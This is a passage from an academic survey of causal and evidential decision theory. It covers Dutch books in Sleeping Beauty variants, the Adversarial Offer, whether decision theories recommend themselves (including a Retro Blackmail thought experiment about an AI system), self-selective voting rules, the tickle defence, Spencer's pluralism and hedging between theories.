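Everyone expects both Sunday bets to break even, and a tiny bonus would make them attractive. When Beauty wakes, her choice depends on her decision theory as well as her probability for heads. A causalist considers only the current bet. An evidentialist assumes that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days, so she doubles the payoff for tails.

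Hitchcock's second bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 to a causalist halfer, so she accepts it once the bonus is added, and she loses. An evidentialist halfer values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses it. Briggs's second bet is worth ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0 to an evidentialist thirder, so she accepts it. A causalist thirder values it at about −3.3 and refuses it.

Briggs also proves that causalist thirders and evidentialist halfers are immune to Dutch books in problems of this kind. Because tails leads to two awakenings, a causalist thirder gives tails twice the probability of heads, while an evidentialist halfer counts the payoff on tails twice. Both therefore accept the same bets. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers in this way, arguing that CDT doesn't suit the problem.

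The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) drops this assumption. In its version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday before she wakes on Tuesday. One coin toss determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. She can bet once on Sunday, and again each time she wakes in a white or black room.

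| | Second coin says grey | Second coin says opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | 22 | −20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −24 | 9 |
| Number of white or black rooms | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so she accepts it. If she then wakes in a white room, three sequences remain possible (white then grey, white then black, and black then white). Halfers and thirders should agree that these are equally likely, so her probability for "opposite" is 2/3. A causalist values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidentialist treats accepting it as a sign that she also accepts it in the black room, so she values it at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and accepts. By the same reasoning she accepts it in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2 overall.

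Conitzer argues that she errs by considering a biased selection of black rooms. Accepting the bet in a black room loses money only if the sequence is black then grey, but waking in a white room rules that sequence out. She therefore counts the gains she would make in black rooms without the losses.

An evidentialist Beauty could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable when Beauty has no reason to think the colour matters. Similarly, if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

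Causalist thirders refuse this bet, but *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against them in another generalised version of the problem. The paper argues that they lose because CDT gives weight to outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible, as it did to the $10 that Suzie could win only by breaking a law of nature. Each of the two theories is therefore open to a Dutch book whether its followers are halfers or thirders.

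### Does the trader cheat?

A causalist might say that the seller in the Adversarial Offer wins because he knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside.

This answer isn't quite enough, because the process of offering bets has to be fair, whatever the trader knows. Hitchcock illustrates this with a pair of bets against a thirder. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and on Monday she pays $20 for one that pays $30 on tails. She loses $5 either way. But she gets the second offer only on Mondays. If she knew this, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, so her probability for tails would go back to 1/2 and she would refuse.

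The Adversarial Offer also passes this stricter test. The seller offers both boxes at the same price whatever the prediction was, so the buyer learns nothing from the offer. The prediction affects only what the boxes contain, and the buyer knows how. A causalist who objects to the Adversarial Offer would also have to object to Newcomb's problem, which is the basis of her main argument for CDT.

She could instead try to be unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller couldn't foresee the result, she would gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires her to toss the coin, because the toss can't have a higher U than the better of the two boxes. And if the seller empties both boxes when he sees her take out a coin, tossing it causes her to lose money, so CDT requires her to pick a box without it. Some agents, such as a deterministic computer program whose code the seller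 has read, can't be unpredictable.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version of CDT in which the buyer has several probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty on one distribution and box 2 is probably empty on another, so she buys neither. She still takes M in Gallow's game, because M is worth $10 more than L on every distribution. This seems to be the most promising repair, since it keeps the argument from dominance. But she turns down both boxes even though she knows that at least one contains three times its price. Solomon's appeal to risk aversion is less plausible here than in the Frustrater, because the buyer would have to refuse an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1.

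### Tragedies without irrationality

Gallow excused the causalist for paying the $60 switching fee, treating it as a tragedy of the commons among her successive selves. Brian Hedden has also argued that an agent can foreseeably lose money over time in this way without being irrational. The defence fits the buyer on Monday quite well, since she does the best she can given what will happen on Tuesday.

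*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a similar reply on behalf of evidentialist thirders. If Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would commit to taking only Briggs's first bet, because taking both guarantees a loss. But that is a reason to make a commitment, and she can't make one. On waking, she should therefore act on what she then believes, which is that the second bet is a good one.

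I find the comparison with a group less convincing than it first appears. In a tragedy of the commons, each person gains something at the others' expense, but the buyer's selves share a bank account and want the same thing, as do Beauty's. Conitzer makes a related point about a version of the Dutch book without memory loss, in which two Beauties wake in separate rooms and bet from a joint account. The familiar cases where rational people do badly together depend on their having different preferences, but the two Beauties have the same preferences.

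Oesterheld and Conitzer object that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that justifies the buyer's change of view. A causalist who abandons her plan in Newcomb's problem can point to the prediction having been made, and an evidentialist who abandons hers in the transparent version can point to having seen the money. But here the seller made his prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence it on either day, and she learns nothing new about the boxes. Her view of the purchase changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

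A causalist could avoid paying on Monday by following whatever policy she would have committed to at the start. She would then never opt out, because buying nothing always leaves her 20 cents better off than opting out. However, this makes her choices depend on when the problem starts. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the problem starts with the peppermint, her policy is to take one box, because on Thursday she could still have influenced the scan. If it starts on Saturday, she takes both boxes, yet it is hard to believe that including the peppermint decision should change how many boxes she takes.

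None of this helps with the original Adversarial Offer, where the buyer makes only one choice, so her loss can't result from poor coordination between selves. She can defend a purchase that loses 25 cents on average only by rejecting such averages as a guide to choice, as she does when she takes M. But dominance supports taking M over L, and it doesn't support buying a box, because neither box dominates buying nothing.

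### Self-doubt

Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal self-doubt instead of incoherence. An agent is self-doubting if she suspects that her beliefs are, or will become, incoherent. In an example from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she will take the drug is open to a Dutch book, because her present beliefs don't match the ones she expects to have. But she shouldn't raise her present confidence that she can fly. Briggs separates the two kinds of Dutch book by asking whether the bets lose money in every possible world, or only in worlds where the agent's beliefs would lead her to accept them. The second kind shows only self-doubt, which can be reasonable.

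Like the person about to take the drug, the buyer who pays on Monday loses money because of what she expects of herself. But the person about to take the drug thinks her later belief will be mistaken, and a causalist can't say the same about buying a box on Tuesday, because CDT recommends it. The causalist can use Briggs's distinction to excuse the payment only by admitting that the purchase is irrational.

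Beauty has a better claim to this excuse because Briggs counts expected memory loss as a reason for justified self-doubt. The excuse doesn't cover Conitzer's two Beauties, who forget nothing, but a joint loss by two people is weaker evidence that either is irrational.

### Can any theory escape?

Someone who refuses every trade escapes every money pump, so immunity alone doesn't make a theory acceptable. A more useful way to escape is to choose a whole policy at the start by its expected value, as Meacham's cohesive decision theory and updateless decision theory do. An agent who chooses this way and is free to refuse every trade has a policy worth 0 available, so she never adopts one that is sure to lose money. In Conitzer's game, for example, she would take the bet on Sunday, which is worth 1, and refuse the others.

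This guarantee covers only sure losses, and only when refusing everything costs nothing. An agent who follows a causal version of the rule still buys a box in the Adversarial Offer if the prediction came before the point from which she evaluates her policies, and she loses 25 cents on average. An agent who follows an evidential version buys nothing, but she would also leave $900,000 behind in a transparent box.

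## Whether a theory recommends itself

An agent can settle in advance what she will do later by picking a policy or, more generally, a decision theory. We can therefore test whether each theory is self-recommending, that is, whether it permits her to pick that same theory. A theory that fails this test is self-undermining.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, prefers the self-recommendation test to money pumps. A money pump shows that a theory does badly in one series of choices, but the theory may do well enough in other situations to make up for it. Weighing its good results against its bad ones requires a decision theory, and Pettigrew avoids begging the question by using the theory under examination. The test also involves only one choice, so nobody can blame a failure on poor coordination between successive selves.

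In Pettigrew's version, the options are theories. Each state specifies which problem the agent will face and which state of that problem is actual, and a theory's value is the value of the option she would choose by following it. If her choice of theory neither affects these facts nor gives her evidence about them, maximising expected value is self-recommending. It picks an option with the highest expected value in every problem, so no other theory can do better on average across the problems she might face. Several rivals are not self-recommending, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which can give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes.

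Passing the test proves little, since a theory that permits every option also permits itself. Yudkowsky observes in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that the rule of choosing the alphabetically first option passes too, because no decision theory's name comes before "alphabetical".

### A causal agent changes her method

An agent's choice of theory does affect her later problems if a predictor examines her after she chooses. Suppose a causalist expects to face the million-dollar Newcomb problem and can first rewrite her own decision rule. If she keeps the rule, the predictor will foresee that she takes both boxes, and she will get $1,000. If she adds an exception for Newcomb's problem, he will foresee that she takes only one box, and she will get $1,000,000. Both results would be causal effects of what she does now, so CDT requires her to add the exception.

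Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the advice depends on when she gets the chance to change. Their case has four steps:

1. The agent can change her method.
2. Someone copies her.
3. She and the copy can each change their method.
4. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

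At step 1, the copy will inherit whatever method she adopts. She should change her method, because one that cooperates will earn her 2, while CDT will earn her 1. If she misses this chance, under CDT she should leave her method alone at step 3, because the copy already exists and she can't affect what it does. If p is her probability that the copy will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2p to her and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Her values are the same at both steps, and she foresaw the copying.

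### Predictions before and after the change

According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT recommends that she change to a method that keeps judging later choices by what she could causally affect at the moment of the change. For each later problem, the new method picks the policy that would have had the best effects if she had adopted it at that moment, so she would not always take one box.

Gallow's two-box example illustrates the result. Suppose she changes her method on Tuesday and plays the game twice on Friday. One predictor examined her on Monday, and another will examine her on Wednesday. Both are 90% reliable, and p is her probability that Monday's predictor expected her to take L.

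| | Value on Tuesday of a rule that takes L | Value on Tuesday of a rule that takes M |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction made on Monday | 100p | 100p + 10 |
| Prediction made on Wednesday | 90 | 20 |

On Friday she takes M in the game with Monday's predictor and L in the game with Wednesday's. Both predictions are in the past by then, but the rule she adopted on Tuesday influenced only Wednesday's.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this leaves her open to exploitation by anyone who has a record of what she was like before the change. In their Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can change how it makes decisions after he obtains the code but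 before he decides whether to release the virus.

The system would be better off if the blackmailer could infer from its code that it was going to adopt a rule of never paying. However, CDT treats his inference from the old code as fixed. If he releases the virus, paying saves $50 million, so CDT gives the system no reason to adopt the rule. If the system were certain that he would release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid having the rule.

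EDT is not self-recommending either. The evidentialist pays $60 to avoid learning what Gallow's boxes contain. If she could change her decision method first, she would adopt one that takes L even after looking.

### Advice to follow another theory

A theory can imply that people should follow another theory without being false by its own standard. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) discusses the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. Someone who can't lie convincingly, like the hitchhiker in the desert, may do better if she is disposed to keep promises at her own expense. If she could acquire this disposition only by believing that keeping such promises is rational, the self-interest theory implies that she should acquire that belief, even though the belief contradicts the theory. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies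 that everyone should believe some other theory.

He maintains that "to be self-effacing is not to be self-defeating." The self-interest theory gives each person the aim that her life go well, and believing the theory is no part of that aim. If she gives up the theory on its recommendation and her life goes better, she has achieved the aim it gave her. The theory would face a serious problem if it also included the claim that the true theory is always the best one to follow. CDT includes no such claim. It evaluates continuing to follow CDT by its effects, like any other option, and those effects can be bad even if CDT is right about every choice.

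Parfit supports this with a case based on Thomas Schelling's work. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he begs the robber to go ahead because he loves his children. The threats are now useless, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man did under its influence was still irrational.

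Parfit also rejects the kind of inference that treats CDT's advice to adopt a method as support for that method. He argues that if the self-interest theory is true, any belief that contradicts it is false, and if the theory is false, its advice is no evidence for anything. He also imagines someone enslaved on an island by a man who has a bomb and always carries out his threats. She frees herself by making herself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. One day the man forgets that she has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and they die. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it over the coconut. This example probably won't persuade someone who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see that both boxes are full, since that person already accepts large losses for the sake of a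 good policy.

### Is it a fault?

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT's advice counts against it. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and they reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of rational action endorses. They also find it strange to suppose that parents might have to hide the correct theory from a daughter they love in case she follows it and does worse. They report that Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, accept the inconsistency and consider it rational.

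Joyce had explained part of his view in a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes. In Joyce's example, Rachel takes the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, while Irene refuses it and gets rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses. But she is wishing for Irene's options, since Irene could get a million dollars and Rachel never could. Rachel can therefore want to become like Irene before the prediction is made and still think that everyone should take the $1,000 afterward.

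Schwarz agrees that an agent should commit herself to taking one box if she can do so before the prediction. He thinks this turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. That description fits a simple commitment better than it fits Soares and Fallenstein's new method, which can compute what to do in problems the agent never thought of. But a causalist doesn't need the description, because she can say that the later self does decide, but irrationally, like the man who took the drug.

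Pettigrew's argument for the requirement is harder to answer. Suppose a theory is correct, so it permits exactly the rational options. If it is self-undermining, one of its correct verdicts is that using it is irrational. But how could it be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct? One answer, suggested by Parfit's cases, is that using a theory can have effects besides the choices it leads to. Pettigrew's set-up leaves out such effects, since a theory's value there depends only on the options it selects. A theory that fails the requirement there implies that using it is irrational because of the options it selects, which seems a serious fault. CDT's failure before a Newcomb problem is different, because the predictor responds to the agent's method before she chooses.

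In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) defends a standard on which this difference would matter less. On this standard, practical rationality means reliably producing what the agent values, given her beliefs, and Greene recommends following the plan that was best at the beginning. A causalist will reply that the standard assumes what the "Why aren't you rich?" argument is meant to establish, that ending up poorer counts against an agent's rationality.

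### No theory passes everywhere

For any decision theory T, we can describe a situation in which an agent does worse by following T. Tomorrow a scanner will examine her method, and she will get $1 million if it is anything other than T and nothing if it is T. The payment doesn't depend on anything else she does. Today she follows T, cares only about money, knows all this, and can switch to another theory for free.

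Switching gets her $1 million and staying gets her nothing. T can permit her to stay only if it permits her to take nothing when she could have $1 million for certain. So no theory that forbids such choices is self-recommending in every problem. Adding an exception to T for this scanner doesn't help, because the result is a new theory that another scanner could punish. The alphabetical rule avoids this problem because it ignores payoffs. An agent could also keep T because she values it for its own sake. Yudkowsky describes a causalist so proud of her clear thinking that no bribe would make her give it up, but he regards this as a trivial kind of consistency.

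The requirement is therefore reasonable only for a restricted class of problems. Yudkowsky accepts this because of a case in which a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. She should rewrite her method to save her daughter, but he doesn't count this against maximising expected value. He distinguishes problems by which facts about the agent can affect her payoffs.

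| What can affect the payoff | Example | Which method recommends itself |
|---|---|---|
| Only what she has actually done | Carrying an umbrella | CDT |
| Also what she is going to choose | Newcomb's problem | Making whichever choice is best to be predicted to make |
| Also how she reaches her choice | The alphabetical boxes | No method that always seeks the highest payoff |

Yudkowsky considers Newcomb's problem fair because everyone who makes the same choice faces the same prospects, however they arrived at it. A causalist can answer that the predictor's opinion of an agent is as fixed as her genes when she chooses, and that only problems in the first row are fair. Each side's theory then recommends itself in the problems that side calls fair, so the test can't settle which theory is right.

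Fairness is also difficult to define precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, who follows their functional decision theory. The rules mention only actions, but Fiona always loses, while people who follow other theories may win. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives a million dollars to people she believes are disposed to take both boxes. He thinks it looks completely analogous to the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems that punish an agent for what she would do in a different problem. That restriction seems sensible, but a causalist has no reason to exclude only those problems.

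### Voting rules that select themselves

Social choice theorists have proved a more exact result about voters who judge each voting rule only by the candidate it would elect, and who use their present rule to decide whether to keep it. New Zealand's voters did something similar in 1993, when they replaced first-past-the-post with a form of proportional representation.

First past the post, or plurality rule, elects the candidate with the most first-place votes. A small example shows that when voters use it to choose a voting rule, it can select a different one.

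| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x | y | z |
| 3 | y | z | x |
| 2 | z | y | x |

Plurality elects x. Majority rule elects the candidate who beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Here that is y, who beats x by 5 votes to 4 and z by 7 to 2. If the voters use plurality to choose between the two rules, the five who prefer y to x vote for majority rule, and plurality loses.

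*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) recounts Koray's 2000 proof that this problem affects almost every rule. Koray considered rules that treat all candidates alike and elect any candidate whom everyone ranks first. If voters can have any strict rankings, the only such rules that select themselves from every finite set of rival rules are dictatorships, where one voter's favourite always wins. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator never prefers another rule's winner to her own favourite.

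A pairwise test requires only that a rule survive a vote against one rival at a time. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that a rule that treats candidates alike passes this test if and only if it passes Koray's, so again only dictatorships pass. If we consider only elections in which some candidate beats every other by a majority, then majority rule is the only rule that treats both candidates and voters alike and passes either test.

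Condorcet's three voters show why the restriction matters. Their preferences form a cycle, so majority rule elects nobody. Suppose we complete the rule by electing the first voter's favourite in such cases. It then elects x, which the second voter ranks last. If a rival rule always elects the third voter's favourite, z, the second and third voters both prefer the rival, so the completed rule selects the rival over itself by majority.

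The comparison with decision theories supports treating self-recommendation as a condition on a restricted class of problems. It also confirms that passing doesn't show a rule is good, since dictatorship passes everywhere. But voting rules and decision theories fail for different reasons. In Koray's setting, voting rules fail because the voters disagree about the candidates, and nobody rewards or punishes them for the rule they use. Causal decision theory fails because a predictor responds to the agent's method of deciding, even though she has only one set of values.

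Koray's theorem therefore doesn't show that a single agent's decision theory must undermine itself. If she has one fixed ranking of her options, she is the only voter, and a rule that picks her favourite is a harmless dictatorship. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Briggs's elections. Koray's proof concerns a single group of voters who judge both the candidates and the rules, but Briggs's elections have one voter for each option, so the voters change with the options. In a choice between boxes, they are the selves who take each box, whereas in a choice between theories they would be the selves who adopt CDT, EDT and so on.

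## Accepting dilemmas, limiting the domain or ranking the conditions

Someone who finds all the conflicting conditions compelling may not want to reject any of them. Usually, the only assumption she can then give up is that every decision problem has at least one permissible option.

### Problems with no right answer

Khan (2023) says in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Gibbard and Harper thought CDT's instability in that case was the right answer, because neither city is ratifiable. The best argument for accepting such dilemmas is that several demands can be genuine even if nobody can meet them all. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once will break a promise whatever she does, but we still consider both promises binding. Likewise, whichever city the man in Damascus chooses, he will think the other is better as he sets out, and this is a fault in his choice. The comparison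 isn't perfect, because the promiser caused her own dilemma and he didn't.

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, holds that a rational permission must be able to guide the agent. He argues that an agent can choose X because it maximises some quantity only if she knows that it does and would still know this on the supposition that she chooses X. No option passes this test for U in Death in Damascus. But an option that maximises D always passes it for D, so the agent always has some quantity that can guide her choice. A defender of dilemmas can reply that a standard isn't correct just because someone can follow it.

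An agent in a dilemma still has to choose something, and will want to know which impermissible option is the least bad. In Dicing with Death, for example, buying the toss seems less bad than going straight to a city and almost certainly dying. But if we rank the impermissible options, the conflict returns. Suppose we call Gallow's two-box game a dilemma because M dominates L and L has the higher D. We then have to decide whether it is worse to choose a dominated option or one with a lower D, and causalists and evidentialists will disagree about that as they did before.

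### The tickle defence

One can also keep every condition but apply them only to problems in which the agent's choice gives no evidence about the state. D and U are equal in those problems, so the main conflicts disappear. However, people still have to choose in the excluded problems, and not all of those involve superhuman predictors. In the million-dollar Newcomb problem, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a close friend might be that accurate.

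Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that an agent's choice provides much less evidence than it seems to. Briggs relies on this argument, known as the tickle defence, to explain why most decisions involve no conflict. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money.

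Eells thought that self-knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose half of all people have a gene that causes cancer and also tends to cause a craving for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. The craving affects 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do, whether or not they have the gene.

| What she knows about herself | Chance of the gene if she smokes | Chance of the gene if she doesn't |
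|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| She has the craving | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She doesn't have the craving | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The general argument runs as follows.

1. A common cause of the state and the choice can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. So, given what she knows, her choice is no further evidence about the common cause.
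4. The choice is evidence about the state only because it is evidence about the common cause.
5. Therefore P(K | X) equals P(K), and D(X) equals U(X).

In his version, Jeffrey held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation and learns nothing beyond these from her act, and he didn't mention common causes.

Premise 1 is doubtful in Newcomb's problem because the predictor may base the prediction on whether the agent is an evidentialist, whereas Eells assumed that the common cause has very little influence on the agent's decision rule. Premise 2 excludes people who don't understand their own motives, but Eells thought a decision theory should apply to less sophisticated agents too.

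Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argues that the defence can fail even if the choice stops providing evidence. A man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. But he believes that the screen flashes a subliminal advertisement whenever there is popcorn, and that he will go to buy some only if the advertisement influences him.

| | There is popcorn | There is no popcorn |
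|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay seated | −2 | 0 |

If he thinks there is a 2% chance of popcorn, U is −9.6 for going and about 0 for staying, so he should stay. But D is nearly 10 for going, because going is strong evidence of popcorn. If he follows EDT, he becomes confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. He may end up nearly certain of popcorn whether he goes or not. His choice is then no longer evidence of popcorn, but D still favours going.

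Eells might reply that a sudden wish for popcorn is the tickle, and that the man should ask where it came from. This seems right, but asking that question is already causal reasoning. Jeffrey's ratifiability condition doesn't help either. If the man supposes he has decided to go, he is nearly sure there is popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If he supposes he has decided to stay, learning that he was going anyway would suggest that the advertisement had influenced him, so staying isn't ratifiable. Sobel thinks the tickle defence looked promising only because people tested it on problems with a dominant option, where the right choice doesn't depend on what the agent ends up believing.

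### Huttegger's model and Death in Damascus

Skyrms found that an evidentialist who starts out undecided about Newcomb's problem ends up most likely to take one box, with some chance of taking both. Eells answered that an agent may feel an urgent need to decide, but Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of her preferences.

In Huttegger's own model, as the agent deliberates, she becomes more confident of choosing whichever option has the higher D. Separately, as she learns about her own motives, the probabilities of each state given her different options move closer together. In Gallow's game, let q be the probability that he predicted L given that she takes L, and r the probability that he predicted L given that she takes M. D(L) is 100q and D(M) is 100r + 10, so EDT favours L only while q exceeds r by more than 0.1.

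| q | r | D(L) | D(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 54 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 60 |

She ends up taking M however q and r come together. Huttegger thinks the two theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective. She might, for example, believe that the predictor understands her decisions better than she does, which seems natural if the predictor is very good.

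Khan applies the model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. D is 10s for staying and 9 − 10f for fleeing, so staying is better whenever s + f is greater than 0.9. If Death is 99% reliable, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, and they add up to 1. If they approach each other at the same rate, both reach 0.5, but their sum is still 1. The evidentialist therefore becomes certain that she will stay, while a causalist who deliberates as Joyce recommends settles on about a 45% chance of fleeing. (Khan gives 47.4%, but U is equal for the two cities at 44.9% if Death is 99% reliable.)

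The evidentialist would reach the causalist's confidence in fleeing only if s and f changed at different rates and became equal just as she reached it. Khan considers these assumptions forced. They aren't needed in Newcomb's problem because the verdict depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and deliberation reduces that difference to zero.

The evidentialist's final beliefs are also odd. She is certain that she will stay and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, though she knows he finds 99% of people who stay. If she knew the motives Death relied on, she should be nearly sure where he is. She would then want to go to the other city, and the instability would return.

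### Conditions with exceptions

Dominance could instead be a defeasible rule, one that holds unless something about the case defeats it. Spencer and Wells reject dominance as a universal requirement but still take both boxes, for reasons based on guidance and actual value. The Semi-Frustrater case shows why one might want exceptions. The agent gets $1 more by pointing to a given box with her left hand than with her right, but that seems a weak reason to use her left hand when the money would then certainly be in the other box.

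Spencer keeps a weaker condition, which requires an agent to choose any option that strictly dominates every other option. This rules out L in Gallow's game but says nothing about the Semi-Frustrater, where no option dominates all the others. However, the exception has consequences for IIA. Suppose she may point to the black box with her right hand, and then someone takes the white box away. Pointing with her left hand now dominates her only other option, so the weaker condition requires it. An option that was permissible on the larger menu is impermissible on the smaller one, which violates IIA. (Gallow's revised IIA allows this, because the four original options form a cycle.)

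Spencer also rejects both conditions in Briggs's theorem, which he calls a Pareto principle and a self-sovereignty principle. He thinks the Semi-Frustrater refutes the Pareto principle. His case against self-sovereignty is Three Shells, where a reliable predictor has filled three shells as follows.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
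| Take B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only A is ratifiable, but Spencer thinks an agent shouldn't take A unless she is already confident that she will. If he is right about both cases, the two principles that Briggs proved to conflict are both false, so we don't need to reconcile them.

Anyone can claim an exception to a defeasible condition. An evidentialist could say that the predictor's reliability defeats dominance in Gallow's game, just as it does in the Semi-Frustrater. To answer, a causalist has to state when dominance is defeated. She then has a narrower condition without exceptions, which may conflict with other conditions. Ranking the conditions would avoid the need to list exceptions, because the higher-ranked condition would apply whenever two conflicted. But a fixed ranking can be too crude. For example, if ratifiability always ranks above D, the agent must take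 the $5 shell.

### More than one standard

Spencer concludes that no single quantity makes options permissible in every problem. In the simplest version of his pluralism, the agent goes by U if some option maximises U and would still do so supposing she chose that option. Otherwise she goes by D. She therefore takes M in Gallow's game, does not press the Psychopath Button, buys the toss in Dicing with Death and takes the envelope in the Frustrater. She also takes the guaranteed $60 in the button game, which none of the theories that weigh regrets requires.

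Spencer rejects this version because of a case called the Meta-Frustrater. An agent points to one of two boxes with either hand, and gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. A predictor has put $100 in the box he didn't expect her to choose. He is either a good predictor, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. Someone else had already perfectly predicted which hand she would use, and gave her the good predictor if it was the right hand and the poor one if it was the left.

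| | Good predictor | Poor predictor | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand | 15 | 55 | 15 |
| Left hand | 10 | 50 | 50 |

No option is ratifiable, so the simple version uses D and recommends the left hand. But which predictor she faces is already settled, and using her right hand is worth $5 more either way. Spencer thinks using her left hand would be paying for good news.

His full theory, U-pluralism, begins with states that describe the laws of nature and all of history up to the choice. If no option stably maximises expected value over those states, the agent removes the latest part of history from them and tries again, valuing each option within a state by its D in that state. In the Meta-Frustrater, she stops when the states specify which predictor she has but not where the money is, so she uses her right hand. If she has to remove everything, she values each option by its D alone.

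This handles many cases, but it makes the order of past events matter. If the predictors had filled the boxes before anyone chose between them, U-pluralism would recommend the left hand. Spencer isn't sure that this is wrong, though it is hard to see why the order should matter once both events are over. The theory's recommendations can also change abruptly. If the agent facing Three Shells thinks she is equally likely to choose B or C, she must take A when she is 66% confident that she will take it, but not when she is 65% confident.

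Spencer argues for trying U first because it scores best among the quantities that depend only on the agent's beliefs and values. He ran a computer simulation of 15,000 random problems and found that, with U's average score set to 1, D's was 0.964. But he scores a quantity by the U of the options it selects, so an evidentialist has little reason to accept the result.

In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales defends a different kind of pluralism, on which "rationally permissible" has no fully determinate meaning and EDT and CDT are two ways of making it precise. This could explain why the dispute has lasted so long. But each theory still violates one of the conflicting conditions, and someone facing Gallow's boxes learns only that there is no definite answer about which to take.

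### Hedging between theories

An agent who doesn't know which theory is right could give weight to both. Nozick noticed that people's verdicts on Newcomb's problem depend on how much is at stake. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, uses a similar idea to explain why people side with CDT about smoking and with EDT about the Psychopath Button. On the simplest version, an agent whose confidence in EDT is c, and who gives the rest of her confidence to CDT, scores each option at

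c × D(X) + (1 − c) × U(X).

Suppose we vary Gallow's game so that M holds b more than L. EDT then favours L by 80 − b, and CDT favours M by b. The hedging agent takes L if c is greater than b/80.

| Extra money in M | EDT's margin for L | CDT's margin for M | Confidence in EDT needed to take L |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 79 | 1 | 1.25% |
| $10 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| $70 | 10 | 70 | 87.5% |

Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely to be right therefore takes L when M holds an extra $10, and M when it holds an extra $70. With the earlier figures for the Psychopath Button, refraining beats pressing by 94.5 in D, while pressing beats refraining by only 3.73 in U, so Paul should not press the button if he is even 4% confident in EDT.

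The argument for hedging is that ignoring a theory that might be right is reckless when the theory implies that a great deal is at stake. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend hedging under uncertainty about norms in general, against rivals such as always following the theory one finds most plausible.

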